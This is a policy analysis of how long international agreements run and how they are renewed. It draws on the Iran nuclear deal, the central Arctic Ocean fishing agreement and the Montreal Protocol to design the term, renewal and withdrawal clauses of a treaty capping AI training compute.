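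Russia and China could not stop the sanctions from returning, but they have obstructed enforcement. In March 2026 they were blocking the appointment of a chair for the committee that oversees the sanctions. Kossaify (2026) reported in *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* that the committee was still paralysed in September.

On 10 September the Council voted 11 to 2, with two abstentions, to hold a meeting on the sanctions despite Russian and Chinese objections. The vote was procedural, so no member could veto it. Later that month, Russia and China vetoed an American proposal to extend the mandate of the experts monitoring the sanctions, which had also received 11 votes to 2, the Greek news site Enikos reported. Resolution 2231 had reversed the effect of the veto only for the decision on bringing the sanctions back. France may look for a way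 to monitor them outside the UN, as other governments did for North Korea.

### Late 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) reported that the United States and Iran signed a memorandum in June to end the war. Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium, and Washington would waive sanctions without permanently ending them. The memorandum allowed 60 days for further negotiation. Arab News' *UN sanctions loom over US-Iran peace deal* (2026) noted that economic relief also depended on the divided Security Council. Ending the UN sanctions now takes an ordinary resolution, which any permanent member can veto. Russia and China, which say the sanctions do not exist, would be voting to lift them.

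The memorandum soon collapsed over shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026). In May negotiators had discussed halting enrichment for 15 years as a compromise. The Russian site News.ru, citing Axios, reported that the United States wanted any violation to lengthen the halt and was willing to let Iran enrich to 3.67 per cent afterwards. By November the United States was demanding written guarantees that Iran would not resume enrichment at all, according to Republic World's *‘Risk of Renewed Conflict’*. Araghchi asked what use an agreement would be if the other side broke it two months later.

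On 12 November Trump said the United States didn't need a deal, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). Before the strikes of June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a fairly short technical step from weapons grade. The IAEA has not been able to verify that stockpile since the strikes, so there is no reliable estimate of Iran's breakout time. In its 13 November report, the agency noted regular traffic at the entrance to the tunnels near Isfahan where it believes Iran keeps enriched uranium, and asked for access as soon as possible.

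## Arctic fishing and the ozone layer: automatic renewal and rules for non-parties

The Iran deal limited an industry that Iran had already built, whereas nine countries and the European Union have agreed to hold back commercial fishing in the central Arctic Ocean before it begins. Their agreement renews automatically unless a party objects, but it can do little about ships from countries that never joined. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which has no end date, put heavy pressure on countries outside it, and eventually every country joined.

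### A ban on fishing that had not begun

The Arctic agreement covers about 2.8 million square kilometres of high seas, beyond the fishing zones of Canada, Greenland, Norway, Russia and the United States. Ice used to cover the area all year, but a significant part is now open water for part of each year. Nobody knows what commercial fishing would do to the ecosystem. Balton (2026), in *This Arctic fishing treaty has kept Russia, China, and the US working*, says that no commercial fishing has ever taken place there. He chaired the negotiations for the US State Department, so he knows the agreement well and has reason to favour it.

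The five coastal states concluded in 2014 that fishing was unlikely to start soon but that the data on fish stocks were poor, according to NOAA's *Agreement to Prevent Unregulated High Seas Fisheries in the Central Arctic Ocean*. The five adopted a declaration in July 2015, then brought in Iceland, China, Japan, South Korea and the European Union. All ten signed the agreement in Greenland in October 2018. It required ratification by all ten and took effect on 25 June 2021.

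The signatories gave up little, because no fleet had to forgo a catch. They also wanted different things from the agreement. Balton explains that the United States could extend the way it manages fishing off Alaska, while China, Japan and South Korea gained recognition as Arctic players. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists preserving and securing Japan's own fishing opportunities among its aims. GMT8 Press' *Our country first hosted the scientific coordination mechanism meeting* (2026) describes the agreement as the only Arctic body in which China shares in decisions by consensus. Limiting frontier AI would be harder for governments, because the companies and their customers already exist.

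### What has to exist before anyone may fish

The text, which Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Agreement to prevent unregulated high seas fisheries in the central Arctic Ocean* reproduces, does not actually use the word "moratorium". Under Article 3, a party may let its ships fish commercially only under rules made by a regional fisheries organisation, or under interim rules that the ten parties adopt together. The second route has several steps:

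1. Scientists from all the parties present their results at least two months before the parties meet, which happens at least every two years.
2. The parties consider whether the stocks could support a sustainable fishery, and decide whether to start negotiating a new fisheries organisation.
3. Once those negotiations have begun and the parties have agreed on ways to keep the stocks sustainable, they can adopt interim rules that allow some fishing.

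Substantive decisions need consensus, meaning that no party formally objects, and any party can declare a question substantive. Iceland or China alone could therefore block this route for as long as the agreement lasted.

One regional organisation, the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission, already has authority over part of the area. Its members are the European Union, Denmark (for Greenland and the Faroe Islands), Iceland, Norway, Russia and Britain. On a literal reading of Article 3, the commission could adopt rules for its part and open it to fishing without the consent of China or the United States. The ten parties seem aware of this problem. At their 2025 meeting they made cooperation with the commission a key priority, according to the CAOFA Conference of the Parties' report, *Fourth Meeting of the Conference of the Parties* (2025).

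### Sixteen years, then five at a time

The agreement's first term lasts 16 years, until 25 June 2037. It then renews for five years at a time unless a party objects, either at the last meeting before the current term ends or in writing at least six months before that term ends. A single objection is enough to end the agreement for all parties when the term expires. A written objection to the first renewal would have to arrive by late December 2036.

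A single party can therefore block fishing during a term by withholding consent, and can end the ban when the term expires by objecting to renewal. A government that had spent years asking for a small fishery and being refused might be tempted to object in 2036, or to threaten to. If the ban lapsed, the parties would still have duties to cooperate under the law of the sea, and they have promised an "effective transition" to any new fisheries agreement. But nothing in the text keeps the ban in force if they have not finished a new agreement by the expiry date.

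A party can also leave at any time on six months' notice, without giving reasons, so the 16-year term is a much weaker commitment than it sounds. But the term still binds the remaining parties when one leaves. If South Korea withdrew in 2028, the other nine would remain bound and would have to treat South Korean ships as they would any outsider's. If South Korea instead objected to a renewal, the agreement would expire for everyone, freeing its rivals' fleets as well as its own.

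### What the research has delivered

The parties had two years to set up a joint research programme and three to write rules for exploratory fishing (catching fish to find out whether a commercial fishery would be possible). They narrowly met the first deadline, approving the programme's framework in June 2023, and approved a plan for carrying it out a year later, according to *The Central Arctic Ocean* by PAME, an Arctic Council working group. The plan begins with two or three years of mapping what is there now, followed by monitoring to detect changes, according to The Arctic Institute's *Charting New Waters* (2025).

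The parties missed the June 2024 deadline for the fishing rules and moved it to their June 2025 meeting in Norway, according to The Maritime Executive's *Nations Push Back the Timeline for Arctic Fishing Rules*. That meeting also ended without a text, and a working group met in Tokyo in February 2026 to continue the work, according to the Inuit Circumpolar Council (2026). In June 2026, as the parties gathered in Brussels, Balton wrote that they were still developing the rules.

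The delay has done no obvious harm to the fish. A party can't authorise exploratory fishing until the rules exist, so a missed deadline leaves the area closed. The WWF Arctic Programme is more worried about what happens after the rules are in place, when it warns that exploratory fishing could become a back door to commercial fishing.

The lack of data is a bigger problem. Four years after the agreement took effect, the parties noted that there had been "little to no mapping and monitoring" in the area. The head of their scientific group, John Bengtson, told them that its success depended on ships, staff and money from national research programmes, and he asked for more of all three. Much of the work so far has gone into standard methods for collecting data, plans for sharing them, and a website whose rules the parties had not yet agreed on. If research continues at this pace, governments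 could reach the 2036 deadline for objections with only a few years of monitoring results.

Some scientific questions have also become political. The parties want to protect vulnerable marine ecosystems, but they disagree about what counts as one. A broad definition would make it easier to keep fishing boats out of large areas. At the 2025 meeting, China argued that sea-ice habitats, feeding and spawning grounds and migration routes should not count, because other fisheries bodies have not classified them that way. Others replied that sea ice is what makes this ocean unusual.

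Still, the parties keep meeting. Representatives of all ten, including Russia, attended in 2025, when the Arctic Council had cut back much of its work because of the war in Ukraine. Participants at a workshop described in the Belfer Center's *Arctic Ocean Governance* (2026) valued the agreement's precautionary approach. WWF-Canada's *A milestone for the Central Arctic Ocean* was more guarded, arguing that the agreement should become the foundation of a wider conservation regime because a ban on fishing doesn't restrict other industries.

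### Ships from countries that never joined

Under Article 8, the parties encourage non-parties to act consistently with the agreement, and they must take lawful measures to deter non-parties' ships from undermining it. On the high seas, generally only the country whose flag a ship flies has authority over it, so a Canadian patrol could not ordinarily arrest a non-party's trawler. But all the surrounding coasts belong to the parties, which could refuse to let the trawler land its catch or refuel in their ports. No non-party has yet tested how the parties would respond.

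An outsider can join only by invitation, and only if it is a state with a "real interest", which the agreement doesn't define. Britain, which belonged to the European Union when the EU signed, expressed an interest in joining in 2024. In response, the parties decided to develop a procedure for such requests. A year later they had a Canadian proposal and generally supported having criteria, but they disagreed about how strict the criteria should be and ran out of time to settle it.

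If an invitation counts as a question of substance, any party, including Russia, can veto Britain's. Meanwhile, Britain can attend as an observer and help make rules for part of the same waters through the North-East Atlantic commission. Inuit representatives also have no vote of their own and take part through the American, Canadian and Danish delegations, although the agreement commits the parties to using indigenous knowledge.

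### The Montreal Protocol's trade bans

Any state can join the Montreal Protocol, and its drafters put states that stayed out at an economic disadvantage. Governments signed it in 1987 to limit chemicals that destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere, which protects people from ultraviolet light. These chemicals were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foams, and halons, used in fire extinguishers. The first version required industrialised countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s.

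A country outside the Montreal Protocol could have attracted factories from countries inside it and sold ozone-depleting chemicals to those countries. The protocol's *Article 4*, as worded in 1987, therefore restricted trade with non-parties in stages. Governments later amended the article, and the table follows the amended version published by the Ozone Secretariat.

| Date | What the parties had to do |
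|---|---|
| 1 January 1990 | Stop importing the original CFCs and halons from non-parties |
| 1 January 1992 | Draw up a list of products containing them, and ban imports of those products within a year of the list taking effect |
| 1 January 1993 | Stop exporting the original CFCs and halons to non-parties |
| 1 January 1994 | Decide whether a ban on goods made with them, but not containing them, was feasible |
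| 1 January 2004 | Stop trade with non-parties in HCFCs, weaker substitutes for CFCs |

The product list included refrigerators and car air conditioners, which mattered to countries that exported manufactured goods. The parties did not ban goods that were made with the chemicals but did not contain them. Electronics factories, for instance, cleaned circuit boards with CFCs, and a customs officer can't tell from a finished radio whether its parts were cleaned that way. In 1993 the parties concluded that such a ban was not feasible (Decision V/17 in the Ozone Secretariat's list).

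From 1993, the original export rule barred only developing-country parties from exporting to non-parties. Other parties could still export to them, but the exports no longer reduced their calculated consumption. The protocol's text, as printed in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1989), defined consumption as production plus imports minus exports, but after 1992 a country could not subtract exports to non-parties. A country with a limit of 100 tonnes that made 120 and sold 20 to a non-party would have been at its limit in 1992, but 20 tonnes over it in 1993. The amended article replaced this rule with a ban on exports to non-parties that applied to all parties.

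Parties also had to discourage exports of CFC-making technology to non-parties and could not give new subsidies for those exports. These restrictions did not apply to equipment for recycling CFCs or developing alternatives, so non-parties could still get help to reduce their CFC use.

### How a non-party could escape the bans

Paragraph 8 of Article 4 lets the parties trade with a non-party if their meeting finds that it is in "full compliance" with the protocol's limits and with Article 4 itself, and has submitted data to prove it. The exemption covered only imports in 1987, and the parties later extended it to exports. A country could therefore avoid the penalties without joining the protocol, as long as it kept to the limits and applied the trade bans itself.

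In 1990 the parties amended the Montreal Protocol in London to cover more chemicals, and trade bans on those chemicals were due in August 1993. According to an official paper from the Global Atmosphere Division, non-parties had until 31 March 1993 to declare that they complied and send their figures. A committee of ten parties helped to check the data.

A developing country that stayed out of the treaty would apparently have had to meet the rich countries' schedule to qualify for the exemption in paragraph 8 and keep its trade. Article 5 let a developing country that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person delay its compliance by ten years, but it gave this right only to "any Party that is a developing country", in the wording printed by the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1989). Paragraph 8 does not extend the delay to non-parties.

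Developing countries that did join had a large allowance. A country of a billion people could have used up to 300,000 tonnes a year, more than a quarter of world use in 1986. Few developing countries were near that limit, but its size explains why other governments wanted China and India to join before they built up their industries.

### Tightening the limits without a new treaty

Parties to the protocol can tighten the limits on chemicals it already lists through an "adjustment" under Article 2(9), which is faster than amending the treaty. A party's proposal has to circulate at least six months before the meeting that decides on it. If the parties try and fail to reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can decide. Originally that majority had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption, which favoured the largest users. Since 1990 it has had to include a majority of the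 developing countries voting and a majority of the others voting.

An adjustment binds every party, even one that voted against it. It takes effect six months after the UN notifies governments, and no parliament has to ratify it. The parties adopted one set of adjustments in Copenhagen in November 1992, which took effect on 22 September 1993, according to a copy of the protocol's handbook on zakonpravo.kz. By then the target for industrialised countries had moved from halving CFC use by the end of the decade to ending almost all of it by 1996. A government that cannot accept an adjustment can withdraw on one year's notice once it has had obligations under the protocol for four years. In practice, the parties have made their adjustments by consensus.

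Adding a new chemical still requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The London Amendment took two years to come into force. To encourage ratification, paragraph 9 of Article 4 treats a party that has not accepted the limits on a chemical as a non-party for trade in that chemical. Under the 1993 official paper, such countries had until 12 May to ratify the London Amendment. Ratification takes effect after 90 days, so a country that ratified later would still have been a non-party when the August bans began.

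### Paying developing countries to comply

At the London meeting the parties also created a fund to cover the agreed extra costs of compliance for developing-country parties, such as new equipment for a refrigerator factory that is giving up CFCs. Industrialised countries provide the money, but a committee with seven members from each group decides how to spend it. In the amended protocol, the parties acknowledged that developing countries' ability to meet their duties depends on this finance and on access to technology. The fund has since approved more than $4 billion in spending.

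China and India had refused to join the Montreal Protocol without the Multilateral Fund. The fund's first three-year budget was $160 million, plus another $80 million if both countries joined. China joined in June 1991 and India a year later. The extra $80 million was about four cents per person in the two countries, so their governments were probably thinking of later payments, which turned out to be much larger.

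### Why almost everyone joined

The protocol took effect in January 1989 with 29 countries and the European Economic Community as parties. It had about 60 parties by mid-1990 and more than 160 by late 1997. In September 2009 it became the first treaty of its kind to include every member of the United Nations, and it now has 198 parties.

Scholars disagree about the cause. The economist Scott Barrett, in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), gives much of the credit to the trade bans. Each country that joined left the rest with one fewer country to trade with, and so with more reason to join. He argues that the threat was also believable, because members wanted to keep CFC production from moving abroad and so had their own reasons to enforce the bans. If he is right, the fact that the parties hardly ever had to punish anyone is a sign that the bans worked.

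Other scholars think that many countries would have cut their CFC use anyway. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler's *The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good* (1997) found that in the late 1980s, before the protocol's limits took effect, many countries had already cut CFC emissions by more than it required. This is consistent with governments following their own interests. Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) makes a similar point about the United States, where officials had estimated that complying would cost the country about $21 billion and prevent more than $3 trillion in harm, mostly from skin cancer. The chemical company DuPont, which expected to sell the substitutes, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs.

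Self-interest convincingly explains why some rich countries cut early. It is a weaker explanation for the hundred or so countries that joined after 1990, most of which used few of these chemicals and had less to gain from acting. The money seems to have mattered most for China and India. Both made their own CFCs, so an export ban alone would not have cut them off, and they said openly what they wanted. South Korea, which exported cars and refrigerators, joined in February 1992, after the parties had agreed on the product list and before the import ban took effect. Taiwan couldn't become a party but followed the limits anyway to protect its exports.

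The ban on imports from non-parties began in January 1990, governments agreed on the fund that June, and substitutes were getting cheaper throughout. A country that joined in 1992 could have been responding to any of the three, so the dates don't clearly separate their effects.

The 2016 Kigali Amendment may provide better evidence. In it, the parties agreed to cut HFCs, substitutes for CFCs that spare the ozone layer but warm the climate. The trade bans for HFCs don't begin until 2033, yet more than 160 parties have already ratified the amendment. Fear of bans so far off can hardly be the main reason most of them ratified. But the fund was already in place, and most of these governments had worked within the protocol for decades, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what a first group of states could expect from countries that had never cooperated with it.

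## How long to agree for, and how to renew

The agreements and proposals described so far differ in how long they last, what happens at the end of the term, and how quickly a party can leave.

| Agreement | Term | At the end of the term | Withdrawal notice | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | To the end of 1936, almost 15 years | Continues until one party's notice ends it for all | Two years | Ended by Japan's notice |
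| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 25 years | Majority decides on a further term or permanence | Three months | Permanent since 1995 |
| US-Japan chip agreement | Five years | Lapses | 60 days, after failed consultations | Replaced in 1991, lapsed in 1996 |
| Montreal Protocol | No end date | – | One year, after four years of obligations | In force |
| New START | Ten years | Lapses unless both agree to one extension of up to five years | Three months | Extended in 2021, expired in 2026 |
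| Iran nuclear deal | 5 to 25 years, depending on the duty | Each duty lapses | None | US left in 2018, UN sanctions returned in 2025 |
| Arctic fishing agreement | 16 years | Renews for five years unless a party objects | Six months | In force, first term ends in 2037 |
| US-China trade truce | One year | Lapses unless both extend it | None | Extended to January 2027 |
| Pax Silica | No end date | – | None | Active |
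| MIRI's draft | No end date | – | 12 months | Proposal |
| Finke's proposal | Five years | Lapses unless the parties accept conditions or add two years | Four months | Proposal |

A long term does not guarantee long-lasting limits. Iran exceeded its uranium stockpile cap three and a half years into a 15-year limit, and any party to the Arctic agreement can withdraw during its 16-year term with six months' notice. By contrast, the three largest navies began building no battleships from 1923 until the naval treaty expired.

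### Why governments choose end dates

An end date can make governments more willing to sign an agreement and more likely to keep it. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) treats an end date as insurance against later events that could change what an agreement is worth to a government. Without it, some governments will refuse to sign because they might be stuck with a bad bargain. Koremenos predicts that governments will use finite terms more often when uncertainty is high and they dislike risk, and less often when finite terms are more burdensome, with much of the burden coming from having to negotiate again.

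An end date can also help compliance. In a hypothetical example, a breakthrough abroad means that a government loses 2 units a month by complying with a compute cap, but it would lose 30 units through damaged reputation and retaliation if it broke its promise. If the cap has 12 months left, the government would lose 24 units by complying, so it waits for the cap to expire. If 36 months are left, it would lose 72, so it cheats.

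Governments used an end date in the International Coffee Agreement of 1962 to settle a dispute over export shares. The agreement gave each exporting country a quota, which also determined its voting weight. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers expected theirs to grow. *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos 2019) argues that the dispute would have been intractable without a limited term and a promise to renegotiate. Governments changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, by which time Brazil's share had fallen from 39.2 to 30.8 per cent. The United States and China could also agree to a limited term and renegotiation if they disagreed about how far a cap should reflect today's gap between them.

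Koremenos tested her theory on agreements drawn at random from the United Nations' treaty collection. The full sample has 234 agreements from 1925 to 2004, on economics, the environment, human rights and security, and most have an end date. The share is over 80 per cent for economic agreements and just over half for environmental ones (Koremenos 2020, *The Continent of International Law*). About 70 per cent of all the agreements allow withdrawal, and 19 per cent have an escape clause, which lets a party suspend a duty without leaving. Only 13 agreements have no end date, no right to withdraw and no escape clause (Koremenos 2016, *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*).

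In 60 per cent of the sample, governments were highly uncertain about how the agreement would work or how its benefits would shift. In a working paper also called *The Continent of International Law*, Koremenos (2009) found the same uncertainty in an earlier set of 145 agreements, affecting 80 per cent of the economic agreements, 68 per cent of the security ones and 48 per cent of the environmental ones. Governments agreeing a cap on AI training would face this uncertainty too.

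One team judged how uncertain each situation was and another recorded the treaty's clauses, so knowing the clauses could not bias the first team's judgements. The results are good evidence about when governments choose end dates, but weaker evidence that end dates make agreements succeed, because the test compares how governments designed their agreements, not how well the agreements worked. The sample also leaves out informal deals, which are what most AI diplomacy has produced so far.

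End dates seem to save negotiating time too. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that agreements without an end date took twice as long to negotiate as agreements that had one or were otherwise short-term. The paper's explanation is that governments bargain harder over terms that will bind them for longer. Governments may also reserve permanent treaties for subjects that are slow to negotiate anyway, which would account for some of the difference.

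### How quickly a cap in FLOP weakens

If better algorithms multiply what developers get from each FLOP by $g$ every year, a fixed cap admits $g^t$ times as much effective compute after $t$ years. The time until it admits ten times as much is

$$t_{10} = \frac{\ln 10}{\ln g}.$$

| Yearly factor $g$ | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | Time until tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 1.8 | 5.8 | 19 | 3.9 years |
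| 3 | 3 | 27 | 243 | 2.1 years |
| 6 | 6 | 216 | 7,776 | 1.3 years |

Scher and colleagues use this factor of three. It is close to the central estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which found that the computation needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months. The 95 per cent confidence interval was roughly five to 14 months, or a $g$ between 1.8 and 5.3. The data end in 2023, before AI systems did much AI research themselves, so negotiators should also plan for a $g$ of 6.

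The cap starts to weaken before the agreement takes effect. Scher and colleagues warn that models trained at their cap when it takes effect could be much more capable than models trained at that scale today. The Arctic fishing agreement took about two years and nine months to go from signature to entry into force. At a $g$ of 3, a cap delayed that long would start about twenty times looser than its drafters intended. The parties could avoid this by applying the cap provisionally from signature, or by writing it as a formula that uses the latest estimate of $g$ on the day it takes effect.

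To keep a cap equally strict, the parties would have to divide it by $g$ every year. If $g$ is 3, a cap of $10^{24}$ FLOP would have to fall to $10^{22}$ in a little over four years. A cluster of 16 H100 chips, the largest that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored, could perform that much computation in about a week. Beyond that point the parties would have to monitor much smaller clusters or rely on other restrictions, so a cap in FLOP has a limited useful life however long the treaty lasts.

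A cap could itself slow algorithmic progress. Researchers often need large experiments to learn whether an idea that works in a small model also works in a big one, and some improvements help only in big models. Companies that could not train larger models might also raise less money for research. The limits on algorithm research in MIRI's draft are meant to lower $g$ directly.

But a cap also gives companies a strong reason to look for efficiency gains, which become the main legal way to improve their models. Chips that would have gone into one large training run could run thousands of small experiments instead. It isn't clear which effect would be larger, so the parties should measure $g$ once the cap is in force rather than assume the old rate continues.

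### Changing the cap without renewing the agreement

These figures are a reason to revise the cap every year or two, but the agreement itself can last longer. The Montreal Protocol has no end date, yet its parties have repeatedly tightened its limits. A five-year AI agreement could revise its cap every year.

How often the parties need to revise the cap depends on how much loosening they can tolerate. If the cap in effect loosens by a factor of $g$ each year, and they will accept up to a factor of $k$ between revisions, they can wait $\ln k / \ln g$ years. A threefold loosening takes 12 months at a $g$ of 3, but only about seven at a $g$ of 6. The agreement's renewal date can depend on slower things, such as how long safety research takes and when governments expect to know whether the cap is working.

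A revision rule needs a default in case the parties fail to agree. If the default is to leave the cap unchanged, as in MIRI's draft, the cap becomes less restrictive in practice with every deadlock. The treaty could instead make the cap fall by a factor of three each year unless the parties choose another number.

That default could also be badly wrong. After five years, the cap would be almost 13 times stricter than intended if the true $g$ were only 1.8, and 32 times looser if it were 6. A technical body could correct the schedule by measuring how much computation developers need to reach a fixed score on a private set of tests. But it would need honest data from companies that regard their training methods as trade secrets and could keep their best methods out of the measurements.

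### Who has to agree to a renewal

Suppose ten parties, including the United States and China, each have a 95 per cent chance of wanting to renew, and their decisions are independent. The renewal rule then has the following effect.

| Rule | Chance of renewal |
|---|---|
| All ten must consent | 60% |
| Renews unless one objects, and half of the unwilling parties stay silent | 78% |
| Seven must consent, including the United States and China | 90% |
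| Any seven must consent | 99.9% |

The first figure is $0.95^{10}$. Under that rule, the agreement has only a 36 per cent chance of being renewed twice, although every party is very likely to want renewal each time.

Automatic renewal helps only if some governments that would not vote to renew would also not object. That seems realistic, because an objection is public and the objecting government takes the blame for ending the agreement. If every unwilling party objects, the chance of renewal falls back to 60 per cent. Automatic renewal also keeps the agreement from lapsing because a busy legislature fails to hold a vote, provided that the legislature approved the renewal clause as part of the original text.

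The 99.9 per cent figure for a simple count of seven is misleading. If China were outvoted, it would have to choose between obeying a cap it opposed and giving notice. If it left, the United States would probably follow, and the agreement would have been renewed only on paper. The nuclear-weapon states wanted more than a bare majority in 1995 for a similar reason. Requiring the consent of the two countries whose departure would end the agreement anyway gives up little in practice and makes the calculation more realistic.

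The parties' decisions would not be fully independent, because a serious AI accident could persuade all ten to renew, and a breakthrough in a non-party country could persuade several to stop. If the parties always wanted the same thing, they would all agree to renew 95 per cent of the time. If no two ever refused on the same occasion, they would all agree only 50 per cent of the time. So 60 per cent is near the bottom of the possible range.

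The renewal rule also changes how parties behave. When each one has a veto, a government that is happy to renew can still threaten to refuse in order to get chips or a tariff cut. Each party's chance of consenting might then fall from 95 to 85 per cent, and the chance that all ten consent would drop to 20 per cent. If only two of the ten had a veto, the other eight would have much less to bargain with.

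Governments could also let experts decide when to loosen the limits. None of the older treaties Finke surveyed specifies conditions that would end the whole treaty, so governments have little precedent to follow. Finke suggests asking American and Chinese AI experts which risks matter and which remedies look promising, but expects their answers to conflict at first. A panel appointed by governments could reproduce the governments' disagreements.

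An expert panel is probably more useful for setting the default than for making the final decision. If the panel found that developers had met the safety conditions, the cap would rise unless seven parties voted to stop it. If the panel found that they had not, the cap would stay the same unless seven parties voted to raise it. A government that disliked the finding would have to persuade other parties to overturn it, and could no longer get its way by refusing to vote.

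Some conditions take little expert judgement to check. Finke mentions requiring each government to submit a report in a set format on how it would handle the effects of advanced AI, such as sudden job losses. Anyone can check whether a government has submitted the report, though a bad plan would also satisfy the condition.

### Leaving before the end

Withdrawal rules are another kind of insurance. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) describes two ways they could attract members. A government knows it can leave if others do or if circumstances change, and a long notice period gives it warning of other members' exits. In an AI agreement, these benefits conflict when an outsider is catching up, because a long notice period also delays a member's own exit.

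Easy exit may also affect how strict the limits should be at the start. *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit* (2018) presents an economic model in which deeper cooperation changes the likelihood that a country will leave, and the possibility of exit makes the best initial agreement shallower. The best agreement in the model never rules out exit. For AI, this is an argument against starting with the strictest cap imaginable. The argument fails if the danger begins at a threshold, because a cap set above that threshold would burden members without preventing the harm.

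A treaty can rule out early withdrawal. The Paris Agreement on climate change barred each party from giving notice of withdrawal in its first three years and then required a year's notice. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but the withdrawal did not take effect until 4 November 2020, the day after he lost the election. The country rejoined under his successor 107 days later. A similar rule would protect an AI agreement from a single change of government, though it would be harder to enforce on a government that believed it was losing an AI race.

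Parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons can withdraw on 12 months' notice, but a party that is in an armed conflict when the notice runs out stays bound until the conflict ends. Military AI would be most tempting during a conflict, so the rule is worth considering for AI agreements, although no state has tested it.

### Preparing for the day the cap ends

Finke notes the risk that AI companies will prepare for the end of a cap, as Britain did for the end of the battleship pause.

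A company might use a tenth of its chips to train a model at a cap of $10^{26}$ FLOP in three months, and the rest to serve its customers. On the day the cap ends, it could switch all its chips to training and reach $10^{27}$ FLOP in the next three months. That model would have ten times the training compute of any the parties' testers had seen, and better algorithms could make it more capable still.

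Limiting how many chips a company can own would prevent this, but the limit would have to include the chips that serve customers. Fewer people could then use AI that everyone already considers safe, and it would cost more. Scher and colleagues instead propose monitoring how companies use their chips. Inspectors would first have continuous physical access, and tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips could later distinguish training a model from running one. This monitoring enforces a cap well while it lasts, but companies could still own the chips when the cap ends.

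Relaxing the cap in steps works better for that problem. The cap could triple on the day the term ends, triple again six months later and disappear after a year. The company in the example would then have to wait a year to use all its chips in one run, and testers could study two intermediate generations of models first. The steps have to be in the original treaty, because parties that have failed to renew are unlikely to agree on them at the last moment.

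Some duties would therefore have to outlast the main limits. Investment treaties often do this by protecting existing investments for years after the treaty ends. An AI agreement could require the parties to announce large training runs and admit inspectors for a year after the cap expired. But governments may have let the cap lapse because they no longer trusted one another, and governments that distrust one another will resent foreign inspectors most.

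The parties could also decide on renewal early. A large data centre can take a year to build, and the company needs land, power and chip orders before that, so a decision 18 months ahead would come before most of the spending. Deciding to renew would make a build-up pointless, but deciding not to would give developers 18 months to prepare, knowing that the agreement would end. The parties would also be deciding on information that would be 18 months old by the end of the term. At a $g$ of 3, algorithms would improve about fivefold in that time.

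A rolling term reduces the importance of any one date. Each year, with at least two years left on the agreement, the parties would decide whether to add another. If they refused, the cap would still apply for two years, during which they could change their minds. The naval treaty would have worked similarly after 1936 if nobody had given notice. Companies could still prepare during the last two years, so the parties would also need the stepwise relaxation.

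### When a temporary cap becomes permanent

The opposite danger is that the parties keep renewing a cap that has stopped being useful. A company that trained a model with $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP before a cap of $10^{26}$ took effect would be protected from new competitors. At a $g$ of 3, others would need about a year and a half to match its model legally, and longer if the treaty also restricted algorithm research. Governments whose companies were behind would welcome the delay too, and the inspectors' jobs would depend on the agreement.

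The drawbacks could be large. Scher and colleagues say their own proposal would mean forgoing beneficial AI, giving up the American lead and imposing costs on industry. They also think it would create some routes to authoritarian abuse, though fewer than the present course does. These drawbacks might be worth accepting for five years while the danger is real, but might not be if the agreement continued for thirty years out of habit.

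Short terms don't reliably prevent this. In 1961 governments negotiated a one-year arrangement limiting trade in cotton textiles. They followed it with longer ones covering more kinds of cloth, and quotas lasted until the end of 2004. Koremenos counts the series of coffee agreements as a success because governments dropped the cartel once it had served its purpose. But that took about 25 years, and consumers might have wanted the cartel to end sooner.

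Of the five agreements in the table that have reached the end of a term, only the Non-Proliferation Treaty became permanent. The other four ended or have had only short extensions. Five well-known cases can't show which outcome is more likely for AI, but they suggest that negotiators should take accidental expiry at least as seriously as permanence.

A long agreement can also be a weak one. Koremenos suggests that governments may accept permanent treaties because the text is vague and asks little of them, and she thinks the temporary coffee agreements changed behaviour more than the permanent convention against racial discrimination. Pax Silica has also been vague and undemanding so far. A numerical cap on AI that lasted four years would be a stronger commitment than a permanent agreement with no numbers in it.

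### Sample clauses

These clauses are for a hypothetical agreement among ten parties, including the United States and China, with an initial cap of $10^{26}$ FLOP. The numbers are starting points for negotiation.

> The limits apply for four years from the day this agreement enters into force.

If the agreement lasts four years and the parties decide on renewal 18 months before it expires, they have two and a half years to collect evidence. They should also avoid an end date just after an American inauguration, since such a date brought New START within days of lapsing. The main weakness of a four-year term is that a government afraid of losing its lead may find even that too long.

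> On each anniversary, the cap falls by the technical body's estimate of the past year's algorithmic progress, or by a factor of three if the body reaches no estimate. Seven parties, including the United States and China, may choose a different figure.

This keeps a deadlock from loosening the limits. After four years at the default rate, the cap would be about $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. The weakness of this approach is that nobody can observe algorithmic progress directly, and companies have reasons to hide it.

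> Each term renews for two years unless the United States, China or any four parties object in writing at least 18 months before it ends.

Under the earlier assumptions, the chance of renewal is then 90 per cent, or higher if some unwilling parties stay silent. National legislatures would approve the option when they ratified the agreement. The United States and China could still demand something from the others in return for not objecting.

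> If the expert panel finds that developers have met the published safety conditions, the cap triples, unless seven parties vote against the increase within 60 days. The cap may not triple more than once in six months.

The parties could loosen the cap before the term ends, and they would have time to test each new generation of models. How well this works depends on the conditions and on who appoints the panel.

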